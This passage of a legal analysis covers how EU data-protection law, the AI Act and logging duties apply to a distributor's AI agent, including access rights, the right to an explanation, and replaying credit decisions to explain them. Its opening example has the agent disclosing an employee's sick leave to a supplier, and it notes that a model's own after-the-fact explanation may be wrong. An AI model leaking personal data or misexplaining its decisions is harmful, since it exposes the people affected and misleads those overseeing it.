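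Action records would help staff find out before Friday whether the agent disclosed anyone else's sick leave. With event records alone, they might have to tell the authority in a first notice that they did not yet know how many people the breach affected.

The sales manager can ask which data the distributor holds about her and who received it. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a company must normally name the actual recipients if a person asks. So the distributor would need to be able to tell her that supplier B had received the information, which it could not do from a log that omitted recipients.

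However, she would probably have no right to an explanation of the agent's logic. The agent disclosed information about her but did not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on her, and an employee approved the message. The right would become relevant if the distributor used the agent to refuse trade credit to people who run their own businesses and nobody reviewed the refusals.

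### Whether the law reaches the model's mechanism

None of the duties in the table generally requires a company to understand the model's internal computation. The logging rules cover what the system did, HIPAA covers activity, the brokerage rules cover messages, and financial controls cover approvals, while directors have to oversee risks. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring that understanding, because high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. But a deployer could often meet this requirement without reading the model's weights.

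The right to an explanation is the hardest case. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company must explain the principles it actually applied, though the Court of Justice of the European Union did not require disclosure of the full algorithm. Publishing a model's weights would not satisfy the ruling, since no customer could understand a decision from them. When a language model makes the decision, the company may not know which principles were applied. Its written instructions show only what it wanted the model to do, and an explanation the model writes afterwards may be wrong.

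Replaying the decision could help explain it. Suppose the agent refuses trade credit to a self-employed fitter with three late payments. The distributor runs the same application 20 times, and the agent refuses it 19 times. With the late payments removed, it refuses twice. The distributor can then tell the fitter that his late payments made a large difference, which resembles the explanation the Court suggested. If the agent had refused the original application in only 11 of 20 runs, an honest explanation would have to include chance, and the fitter would have good reason to contest the decision.

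The Court was considering a credit score, so it did not decide whether repeated runs of a language model would be enough. A company can avoid much of the uncertainty by having ordinary code apply written credit criteria and using the agent only to collect documents. It could also have an employee make the decision, provided she really considers the case and has authority to disagree with the agent. If the company does neither and cannot explain a refusal by testing the agent, it should not let the agent refuse credit on its own.
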